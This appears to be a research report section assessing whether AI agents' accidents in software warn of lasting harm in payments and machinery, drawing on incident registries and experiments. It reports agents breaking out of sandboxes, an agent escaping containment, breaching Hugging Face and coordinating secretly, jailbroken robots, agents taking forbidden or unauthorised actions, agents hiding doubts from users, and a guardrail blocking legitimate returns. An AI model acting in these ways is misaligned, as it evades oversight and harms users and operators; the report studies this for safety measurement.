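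There is good evidence that language models can operate physical equipment, but very little evidence about how often they do harm with it. In *Autonomous Chemical Research with Large Language Models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. The system read the robot's documentation, planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and wrote the code to run them. The team analysed the results and found the intended products. People moved the sample plates by hand but did not make the decisions.

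The model used the wrong name for a command to the heating and shaking device, then looked up the documentation and corrected itself. The error did no harm because the device had no such command. A wrong but valid temperature might have done harm, since the equipment would have applied it. Software tends to catch invalid instructions, but an agent that has learned to rely on error messages will not get one when an instruction is valid but dangerous.

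Other researchers have deliberately produced dangerous behaviour in real robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote prompts that bypassed the safety training of the language models controlling several robots, including a commercially available robot dog, and made the robots carry out harmful tasks in tests. This shows that a model's refusals are a poor safeguard on a robot. The tests don't measure how often accidents happen, because the researchers were attacking the robots, and an owner who asks for ordinary chores may never see anything similar.

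Neither study reports an injury, and neither do Anthropic's usage data, which include some real or simulated laboratory work. But a lack of reported injuries means much less here than it would for Waymo, which must report even minor contacts. If a language model made a warehouse robot drop a box on someone, the accident could be recorded as a machinery injury with no mention of the model. The evidence is too limited to show whether such systems are safe or dangerous.

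Early explanations of physical disruptions can err in the other direction and blame AI for something it didn't do. In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the US for more than four hours after an equipment fault disrupted aircraft communications and radar information. Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day. Edwards, in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, reported that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested AI could be behind this and other outages. The head of the FAA later told lawmakers that a contractor had accidentally triggered the shutdown while trying to solve a network problem, according to Chappell (2026) in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*.

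The ground stop therefore doesn't belong in any count of agents' accidents. Like Knight's loss, though, it did harm that a technical fix couldn't reverse. Engineers restored the network within hours, but by then flights had already been cancelled.

### Whether stronger barriers make up for irreversibility

Those who worry less about agents in these domains have a reasonable reply. Banks, brokers and factories know they can't undo most serious mistakes, so they use approvals, spending limits and interlocks (devices that stop a machine when, for example, someone opens a gate). A programmer's laptop often has none of these. In the earlier notation, *b* could be low enough in payments or machinery to compensate for a low *r*.

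Knight's case helps to show how much a limit can do. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but its unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that, and it eventually lost about 7% of their value. At the same rate of loss, the mistake would have cost around $140,000 if the limit had worked. That estimate is crude, because the account also held shares from other sources and some orders would have been on their way when the limit took effect. But it is fair to think that a working limit would have made the loss thousands of times smaller, even if nobody understood the fault.

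The limit didn't work because nothing connected it to the system that sent the orders. A federal rule had required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind since 2011, and Knight's own review had concluded that its controls complied. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old program, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. After the open, senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen raised no alarm, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

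So outsiders could infer almost nothing about whether the barrier would hold from the existence of a rule, a limit and a human monitor. The reply is persuasive for an organisation that has tested whether its limits stop an order, but for others it assumes what has to be shown. Knight was a regulated firm that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and people connecting agents to their own wallets are unlikely to do better on average. Lobstar Wilde's wallet evidently had no cap that would have stopped a transfer of its entire balance at once.

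Barriers also have to suit the kind of mistake agents make. Banks built many of theirs to keep thieves out, by checking that whoever logs in has the right password or phone. An agent given its owner's credentials would pass those checks. A payment limit or a list of approved recipients applies no matter who is asking, so it should work better against an agent's mistakes.

People often respond to an accident with a safeguard that prevents little beyond a repeat of that accident. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly traded on test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but never considered whether it could stop faulty orders in general. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight still lacked that general protection when a different fault occurred ten months later.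 Waymo's corrective measures after May had a somewhat different weakness, because they didn't fully stop even the problem they were meant to fix.

Waymo's city record is the best support for the reply, because it shows that a company can operate machines where mistakes are permanent and still do less harm than people do. But the low injury rate reflects a driving system built for one task, support staff who can help a car remotely, compulsory crash reports and a regulator that can withdraw permission for one type of road while leaving the rest in place. Someone who connects a general-purpose agent to a payment service or a robotic arm gets none of these automatically.

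### Whether slower deployment buys time

A second reply is that agents are entering these domains slowly, so people will notice problems while few agents can cause them. This describes Waymo fairly well. It drove on freeways for years before it took passengers on them, and it still serves only 15 metropolitan areas.

Slow deployment helps only if it exposes the system to the conditions that matter. Knight released its new code in stages, to a few servers at a time over several days. But the trading programme the code was written for didn't begin until 1 August, so every server received its first real orders from the programme on the same morning, and the staged release gave no warning. Similarly, having an agent draft invoices for six months for someone else to send shows little about what would happen if the agent could send them itself.

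A convincing safety record also takes a long time to build when harm is rare. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new driving system would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before its makers could say with 95% confidence that it did better. In payments, if human clerks caused 100 lasting harms per million, an agent would need to make about 30,000 payments without a lasting harm to show that it was no worse. A small business might take years to make that many, and until then a clean record would be weak evidence that the agent was as safe as a clerk.

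The reply is weakest where no company controls how quickly agents are introduced. A bank can introduce its own agents as slowly as it likes, but the agents that banks detected in October belonged to customers, and a bank has to recognise such agents before it can keep them out. Stein's catalogue showed that public tools for making payments were also multiplying quickly.

The public cases are probably unrepresentative too. Most involve cryptocurrency, partly because anyone can inspect a blockchain and partly because people who run agents in public tend to like cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency payments are also among the hardest to reverse. When an agent pays an ordinary invoice twice, the supplier may return the second payment, and neither company has any reason to tell a reporter. Published payment accidents therefore tend to be transfers that nobody can recall, while published software accidents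 are more often deletions, which people can often repair. Comparing the two would exaggerate the difference between the domains.

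## Incident counts: whether a rise in software accidents is a usable signal

Several groups collect public reports of AI accidents, and some of their totals rose steeply in 2026. If software accidents give early warning of permanent damage elsewhere, a rise in these totals could be that warning. But the totals include only accidents that somebody noticed, blamed on an AI system and made public, so they can rise or fall while the true number of accidents stays the same.

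### How an accident gets into a collection

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an accident and a public record. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and write it down. The record has to reach someone willing to report it, a collection has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that collection's definition of an incident. Small changes in these filters compound. If each filter lets through half of the accidents that reach it, the collection records 1.6% of all accidents. If that share rises to 60%, the collection records 4.7%, so the count triples even though agents cause the same number of accidents.

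The filters also favour sudden, dramatic and novel accidents, especially if the victims are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that collections depend on media coverage and therefore overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A wiped live database is more likely to make the news than a quickly restored file. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the accounts department may never learn that an agent was responsible.

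Even public accidents often appear in only one incident database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two of the main databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They found 20 in the first and 16 in the second, but only six in both, so the two together hold 30. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch, and the same method gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 such incidents. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the databases pick up incidents independently, whereas both rely on the news and so tend to record the same ones.

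Collections can also count one event several times. The OECD's incident monitor, which automatically groups news stories into incidents, has at least five entries on the Hugging Face break-in and related events, from *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) on 25 July to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) on 6 September. The entries in between cover a breached customer account at Modal Labs, the agents' secret coordination and OpenAI's pause in development. Some of these add new facts, but anyone counting entries would see a series of break-ins that summer.

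The OECD's monitor can undercount just as badly. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as agents evading safeguards or deceiving their users. The monitor covers the whole study in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

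### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, took more care over duplicates. They searched 17 types of source for events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check was not independent. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

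The registry separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that somebody only showed to be possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures with no adversary are the registry's closest equivalent to accidents, but many of them don't involve the kind of agent that works in software. The registry includes 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI, and 43 of those did real harm. Subtracting the totals for generative systems from those for all systems suggests that all 44 are among the 92. A generative AI agent itself acted in only 38 of the 92, a small number for more than four years, and 34 of those 38 did real harm.

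Real harm occurred in 98% of the records for physical systems, compared with 24% of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. This gap doesn't show that physical systems are more dangerous, because security researchers publish hundreds of weaknesses in software agents before anyone is harmed, which lowers the second figure. Among failures with no adversary, the shares are much closer, at 43 of 44 for physical systems and 34 of 38 for generative agents. Even these figures show only that people seldom report harmless accidents.

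The registry's figures on autonomy are misleading in the same way. Actual harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants, which act only as part of a user's request, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the records about assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found first. The difference nearly disappears among attacks and accidents in real use, where actual harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents.

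### Why the registry gives no rates or trends

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate how often agents fail, or whether failures are becoming more common, mainly because nobody publishes how many actions agents took, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The counts also depend heavily on who publishes reports. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Leaving that site out raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A rise in incidents from one year to the next may therefore only mean that a new source began publishing reports.

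Media attention, regulation, the number of users and researchers' own tools were all changing at once, and people rarely file a report when a safeguard works. Each incident also counts once, whether it is a deleted folder or a campaign with thousands of victims.

The most important gap for comparing software with other domains is information missing from the sources. Kumar and colleagues created fields for reversibility and financial loss, but public reports included this information too rarely for them to analyse it. Reports on 390 of the 487 events also lack information on whether a safeguard held. The 87 harmful accidents could therefore include 80 restored databases or five, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate from them.

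Kumar and colleagues propose a more modest use for the registry: finding what safety tests miss. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. Every test plants an attacker's instruction in the data a tool returns, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a live database during ordinary work. A few well-documented accidents are enough to reveal that gap, even without an estimate of how common they are.

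### Cyera's count and its sudden rise

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, are much more willing to see a trend. They work for Cyera, a security vendor that stands to gain if companies worry about agents. They gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Only 27 cases came from January to November 2025, and the number jumped in December.

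If the 27 cases are among the 188, the monthly rate could have risen as much as elevenfold. Up to 161 cases would remain for the six months to May 2026, or about 27 a month, compared with 2.5 a month before. The increase is smaller if some of the 161 date from before 2025.

Halamish and Tokarev list 65 deletions of data or code, 19 cases of financial harm, 30 of service or physical disruption and 23 in which an agent silently corrupted or faked results. With their cases of exposed data and poor access control, the categories add up to 218, but they report a total of 188 and don't explain the difference. They may have counted some cases under two headings.

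These categories are a poor guide to how dangerous agents are outside software. Much of the financial harm consists of runaway computing bills. In three cases, agents stuck in loops ran up the same bill, $47,000, so at least two of these may be the same story retold. In another case, a GPT-5 trading agent lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, apparently in the Alpha Arena contest, where losing money was a normal risk of the task. The category for service and physical disruption combines cloud outages with robotaxis that stranded their passengers.

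The count is also an unreliable guide to whether lost data was recovered. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although its founder had announced the recovery a month before they published. A collection that keeps the first version of each story will record too many permanent losses among the accidents that make the news, while missing most of the small accidents that people repaired.

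### Four explanations for a rising count

If *c* is the share of accidents that end up in a collection, the number of records is *N* × *a* × *b* × *c*, and a rise in any of the four would increase it. More use raises *N*, and more reporting raises *c*. More autonomy mainly raises *b*, because people who no longer approve each action can't stop the bad ones, though an agent working alone for longer also takes more actions. Worse behaviour raises *a*, and this is the change most likely to matter for payments and machinery too.

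Use of AI agents has grown. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex, for example, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that incidents in an AI incident index declined relative to AI use. The index covers much more than agents' accidents, and part of the decline may come from journalists losing interest in routine failures. The decline is still a reason not to assume that a rise in the number of accidents means they have become more frequent relative to use.

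The agents' autonomy probably grew as well. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the rise to companies adopting coding agents that work more independently, and do not claim that the models had become more reckless. Their explanation is plausible, but adoption tends to spread gradually, and their count jumped within a month. A new product could cause such a jump, and so could users starting to post their complaints on a website.

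Reporting of incidents has plenty of room to grow. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That is about 209 people, while Cyera's public count for the year stood at 27 at the time. The survey probably covered attacks as well as accidents, and Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for it and helped write the questions. But if even one in eight of those 209 people were describing an accident, their cases alone would roughly match Cyera's count. A modest increase in people's willingness to report incidents could then multiply the public total.

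Shane and colleagues also found a sharp rise, with monthly incidents up 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Both their count and Cyera's depend on people choosing to post about what an agent did, so more interest in agents would raise both. Their result therefore supports Cyera's less than the overlapping periods and different methods might suggest.

Neither count is evidence that behaviour got worse, though it may have. If use grew fivefold and reporting doubled, records would rise tenfold even if nothing else changed, so changes in autonomy or behaviour would account for little of an elevenfold rise.

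### How incidents can triple while agents get safer

Suppose that in one year agents take 100 million actions in software and cause 50 accidents per million, or 5,000 in all. A collection of incident reports that captures 1% of them has 50 records. The next year agents take 500 million actions and cause 30 accidents per million, or 15,000 in all. The collection again captures 1%, which adds 150 records for that year. The yearly number of records has tripled, but the accident rate per action has fallen by 40%.

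People who see only the records don't know the 1% either. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working out how much of an apparent difference unreported incidents could explain. In this example, the same 150 records could have come from very different second years.

| Share captured in the second year | Accidents | Accidents per million actions | Change in the rate |
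|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,500 | 15 | Down 70% |
| 1% | 15,000 | 30 | Down 40% |
| 0.5% | 30,000 | 60 | Up 20% |

The accident rate can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose agents made 100 harmful attempts per million actions in the first year, and half succeeded. In the second year they made only 40, but actions now ran without users' approval and three-quarters of the attempts succeeded. That produces the fall from 50 to 30 accidents per million, a drop of 40%, while harmful attempts fell by 60%. If the same agents also paid invoices behind unchanged barriers, accidents per payment would fall by 60% while the number of software accidents tripled.

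Total harm could still grow. If the number of payments also rose fivefold, lasting harms from them would double even though the agents were safer. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire therefore needs the total, rather than the rate a company needs when deciding whether to trust an agent with its invoices.

### What Bouke's audit adds

Reading fewer incidents more closely can reveal details that are lost in a total. Bouke audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026, all with a primary source such as the developer's own account. In 13 of them, according to the source, the agent carried on instead of stopping or handing the problem to a person. In 20, the environment allowed an effect outside the approved limits, and 19 involved an open route to the internet from a system meant to be closed off.

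The figure of 20 out of 22 is not a sound estimate of *b*, because the reports leave out the attempts that barriers stopped. The two exceptions were experiments that researchers had confined to a sandbox. The reports also provide little evidence about everyday use, because 21 of the 22 incidents happened in training, evaluations or internal tests. The only one from deployment was the deletion of a live database in July 2025. A rise in such reports could simply mean that developers are running more tests or have become more open about them.

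The audit also shows that an incident count can fail to distinguish an agent that tried to stop from one that pressed on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfigured command prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times and still ended up outside its limits.

A change in the tasks given to agents can also look like a change in their behaviour. The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these unsolved tasks on their unauthorised message board as a task that some model had solved. A developer that doubled the number of impossible tasks in its tests might therefore see many more incidents from an unchanged model.

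Disclosure can also be slow. OpenAI's agent breached the Australian data portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not detect this until 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 98 days after the breach. A count that is three months late is of little use as a warning if a company gives the same model access to payments in the meantime.

### A warning from one case

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its warning about losing human control on a single event, the Hugging Face break-in, without any count. One case can show that something is possible, and a thorough investigation can show how it happened, even when the rate of such events is unknown. The warning therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, who won't infer a trend from 487 records.

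The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly keeps within those limits and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel explains that its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, considered the case important because a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system that researchers could examine. The case supports the claim that agents can cause this kind of incident, but not that such incidents are becoming more frequent or will happen next in payments.

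In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question why the panel chose this case. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. They see this as an ordinary failure of security and oversight. The panel partly agrees, writing in its press release that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

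The disagreement affects what we can infer from the case about other domains. If the main problem was the agents' goals, the same model might be dangerous with access to a bank account, whereas if it was poor isolation, a well-guarded payment system might be safe, though a company that neglects one barrier may neglect others. Bouke's split allows for both problems, because the break-in required agents that attempted it and an environment that failed to stop them.

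The known damage was small. Scientific American reported Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The incident was a warning because of the sequence of steps the agents took, but it would add very little to a total weighted by severity.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has built a warning system on that idea. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes patterns of behaviour that would be worrying if observed, and records documented cases as "indications". Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. The first indication is the Hugging Face break-in. Extra news stories about the same event should not raise the level, which is an advantage over counting incidents. But deciding how much one case should raise it takes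 judgement, and the system can't predict how often cases will occur.

### What a count would need to become an indicator

A usable count would need at least four pieces of information, in addition to the causes and stable ratios discussed earlier.

| Information | What it would make possible | What the public collections offer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, such as the number of actions taken | Telling a higher accident rate from more use | No figures for agents |
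| Blocked attempts | Telling changed behaviour from weaker barriers | Occasional cases |
| Recovery outcome | Estimating how much harm lasts | Too few reports to analyse |
| Domain in which the harm occurred | Comparing software with payments or machinery | Partial, under categories that differ |

Suppose a company reported that its agents took 10 million actions in software last month. Barriers stopped 500 harmful attempts, 500 others took effect, and staff fully reversed 495 of those. Anyone could then calculate that *a* is one in 10,000, *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.99. The same figures for payments would show which of the three differed there. If *a* rose in software and then rose in payments at several companies, that would be some evidence that a rise in software is a leading indicator.

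Even this report could mislead people if the company changed its monitoring. A better monitor would detect attempts that the old one missed, so *a* would appear to rise. The company would have to run both monitors together for a while, or recheck a sample of old logs with the new one.

Most of the information about incidents exists only inside the companies that build and use agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these companies can collect detailed data on their own systems, while public databases mostly hold the broad facts found in news stories. Companies have little reason to volunteer the details, since a careful company that logged every blocked attempt could look worse than a rival that logged none.

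Mandatory reporting is one way around this problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But these reports alone would not make a leading indicator, because most of the small, repaired accidents that are supposed to give the warning would fall below the reporting threshold. Regulators would also need regular figures on actions taken and attempts blocked, including from companies that had no serious incidents.

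Bouke's proposed standard covers much of this. The full version is a log with one row per attempt, which would record blocked attempts and any later recovery. His shorter list for incident reports covers whether the task was possible, whether the agent could have stopped, what let the effect through, how many agents took part and when each stage happened. It omits exposure, blocked attempts and recovery, so outsiders still couldn't calculate the three rates even if every developer adopted it. The standard is also only a proposal, and none of the 102 safety evaluations he audited published everything his method needs, even though researchers running a test control the environment and can log whatever they like.

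## Experiments: whether agents behave differently when mistakes are permanent

A rise in software accidents can be a warning of damage elsewhere only if the same tendencies drive agents in both places. Researchers can't test this with incident counts, but they can with experiments that give one model similar tasks in different settings and change one feature at a time. An agent might behave the same when nobody can undo its mistakes, or it might take more care, in which case its record in software would overstate its danger elsewhere.

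### Telling an agent that it can undo an action

Very few experiments vary whether the agent can undo what it does. The most direct test is a small part of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a user tells an agent to cancel a flight booking and gives only the passenger's name. The agent's search tool displays one booking but reports that two match. A careful agent would look at the other booking or ask which one the user meant. Of 36 older agents, 23 acted on the displayed record in more than half of such runs. When the tool listed both records, only six did.

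In the main tests, nobody could undo the action. For 13 of the older agents, Zhao and colleagues also ran versions in which the tool's description said the action was reversible and a second tool could restore the record. Agents that had held back in the main tests acted more often in these versions. In tasks where the request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often.

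So some agents do respond to reversibility, which counts against the idea that they treat every setting like a code repository. They may also attempt more harmful actions in software than in payments. Suppose an agent acts on an ambiguous request 60% of the time when it can undo the action and 25% of the time when it can't. The earlier ratio of 0.7 lasting harms in payments per software accident would then fall to about 0.29. The software accident count could still serve as a warning if that difference stayed the same across models. But if a new model stopped making the distinction, lasting harms in payments could more than double with no change in software.

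The agents also often failed to tell users about doubts while the action could still be undone. Zhao and colleagues consider it acceptable to act on a doubtful assumption if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action is still reversible. Twelve agents acted when the tool reported a second match, and 11 of them mentioned the match to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A restore tool is little help to a user who doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight. The recovery rate *r* therefore depends partly on whether agents tell users about their doubts.

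This test does not isolate the effect of permanence on how careful agents are, because the description and the restore tool changed together and either could have caused the difference. The agents were also told directly that the action was reversible, whereas an agent that pays an invoice may have to work out for itself whether the money can be recovered.

The study did not test its newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in the reversible version. In the irreversible version, they always looked up the second record and never acted. Claude Opus 5.5 explained in one run that it was asking first because "cancelling can't be undone". That is encouraging, if the stated reason was the real one. But when the search tool returned one record with no sign of another, these models acted in 93% to 100% of runs, almost exactly as often as when only one record existed. Their caution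 depended on a hint that something was wrong, and a payment system may not give one.

### Recognising an irreversible action

An agent can take extra care with irreversible actions only if it recognises them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that gives this job to a separate program, which looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. For every tool that changes something, a person first writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches these notes for a complete sequence of undoing steps. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest as the overall score, so a single irreversible step makes the overall score zero. The program blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

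Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, for 18 combinations of model and domain. They compared it with two other guardrails adapted from earlier work: InferAct, which uses a second model to check whether an action fits what the user wants, and SAGA-lite, which keeps a register of compensating actions. POLAR raised the average task score above that of an unguarded agent in 8 of the 18 combinations, compared with 9 for InferAct and 7 for SAGA-lite.

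POLAR's effect differed widely between domains, which the average doesn't show. For four of the six models, it raised the airline score by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, it cut the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.46 to 0.21. The actions it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Customers may have been entitled to these, and a guardrail that blocks whatever it can't reverse will also block many ordinary requests.

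Even the airline gains may not come from recognising irreversible actions. In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of undoing except exact reversal. The airline has no exactly reversible tools, so this version blocked nearly everything that would change a booking. It improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better just because something stops it from acting. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. And because people judged which actions were reversible, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the models would recognise a permanent action.

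A better test would penalise blanket refusal as well as recklessness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this by pairing each task where an agent should act with a similar one where it should hold back. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The benchmark covers holding back in general, but the same design could test how agents handle irreversible actions. For example, each pair could contain one payment that the agent can still cancel and one that it can't.

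Such a test would need correct labels for the tools, and people disagree about those labels. Developers can attach hints to a tool to indicate, for example, that it only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and found that 118 differed from the labels in their registry, with 85 stricter and 33 more lenient. Nobody knows how many of these differences are errors, because the registry's labels are themselves drafts. But an agent that relied on the hints would sometimes go ahead where the registry's labels require approval.

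Agents can fail to recognize that an action is permanent even when it seems to change nothing. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) is a benchmark in which merely reading something can remove, for the rest of the task, an option the agent needs later. An everyday example is a one-time link that expires when someone opens it. An agent that treats reading as safe and writing as risky would miss this danger.

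### Whether the same models misbehave in different domains

For behavior in software to indicate danger elsewhere, a model that is more careless than another in software should also be more careless with payments. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 16 simulated domains, including software releases, databases, calendars, purchasing and customer refunds. In each, the agent had a legitimate task and a permitted way to finish it. The study counted a "loss of control" when an agent's unauthorized action took effect.

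Ying and colleagues independently varied whether the agent was under pressure to hurry, whether a forbidden action was available, and whether the agent had its full instructions or only a summary of its progress that left out the prohibitions. Software that runs agents often writes such summaries during long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text.

| Instructions | Forbidden action available? | Runs with loss of control |
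|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 0% |
| Prohibitions missing | No | 0% |
| Complete | Yes | 9% |
| Prohibitions missing | Yes | 55% |

These figures come from 1,200 runs in the first six domains. Agents with complete instructions still took the forbidden action in 28 of the 300 runs where it was available, so Bouke slightly overstates the finding when he says the effect appears only when weakened constraints meet an opportunity. In ten further domains, agents with complete instructions committed no violations in 250 runs, while agents without the prohibitions committed violations in 62% of runs. Time pressure mattered much less, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% among agents that lacked the prohibitions and could take the forbidden action.

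The models' ranking was fairly stable. The next table compares them in both sets of domains under the same conditions: time pressure, missing prohibitions and a forbidden action within reach.

| Model | First six domains | Ten further domains |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43% | 42% |
| HY4-preview | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 67% | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 80% | 92% |

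Only the two lowest-ranked models change places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.9. This is modest evidence for the leading-indicator claim because it comes from only five models.

Agents took the forbidden action in an average of 62% of runs across all ten domains. The two domains that involve spending money fell on either side of that average. Agents placed a binding order without authority in 80% of purchasing runs and paid out a refund without authority in 48% of runs in the other domain. The average was 49% in the three domains where Ying and colleagues class the forbidden action as an irreversible commitment, and 67% in the other seven. Agents may hesitate slightly before permanent actions, but the gap could just as easily reflect other differences between the tasks, and a binding order is also hard to undo.

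These violations are hard to treat as carelessness, because an agent that has lost the rule "wait for the release owner's approval" no longer knows that it needs approval. Rolling back a faulty release may then be sensible, and agents did so in every run. The violation rates may partly measure how natural each forbidden action looks to an agent that doesn't know it is forbidden. When the summary kept the prohibitions, agents committed no violations in 100 runs across four domains, so shortening the agent's record was harmless in itself.

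Other tests suggest that models' rankings can change even between computing tasks. After several of its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic ran eight models through two new sets of simulated tasks. One set was a "capture the flag" security exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information, but the only solution was outside the permitted area. The other set had coding tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

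| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The rank correlation between the columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 was the best model in the coding tasks and among the worse ones in the security exercise. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, since an automated auditor shaped each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Noise alone could hide a real relationship. Still, someone who had used the coding results to choose the safest model would have chosen one of the worse models for the security exercise. Both settings involve computers, and behaviour could differ more when agents handle payments.

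The agreement between domains in Ying and colleagues' study may therefore come partly from its method. Every domain used the same simulator and the same way of removing the prohibitions, so the ranking may reflect how sensibly each model fills in missing rules in any domain. None of these tests put an agent in charge of a machine, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern extends to physical work.

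### Habits that carry over from one task to another

An agent's memory can also spread its behaviour from one domain to another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a far more serious task, where an inspection would have revealed a reason to ask the user first. In one case, an agent sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified.

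Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never acted unsafely on these tasks without a note, but they often did with one, about as often on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

| Model | Unsafe actions in coding, with note | Unsafe actions in everyday life, with note |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 49% | 58% |

Across all five Claude models in this comparison, the two rates were within nine percentage points of each other. This is the strongest experimental evidence that permission given for tasks where mistakes do little harm can lead to unchecked actions in tasks where they do serious harm. Another model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. A note about not bothering the user also made agents less likely to run checks that wouldn't have bothered anyone.

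Much of the trouble began when the agents wrote the notes. The user had waived confirmation for one minor job, but the agents recorded this as a general rule. Of the 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. Giving the agent the full transcript instead usually did less damage, but it was sometimes just as bad on tasks that involved working through a batch of approved items.

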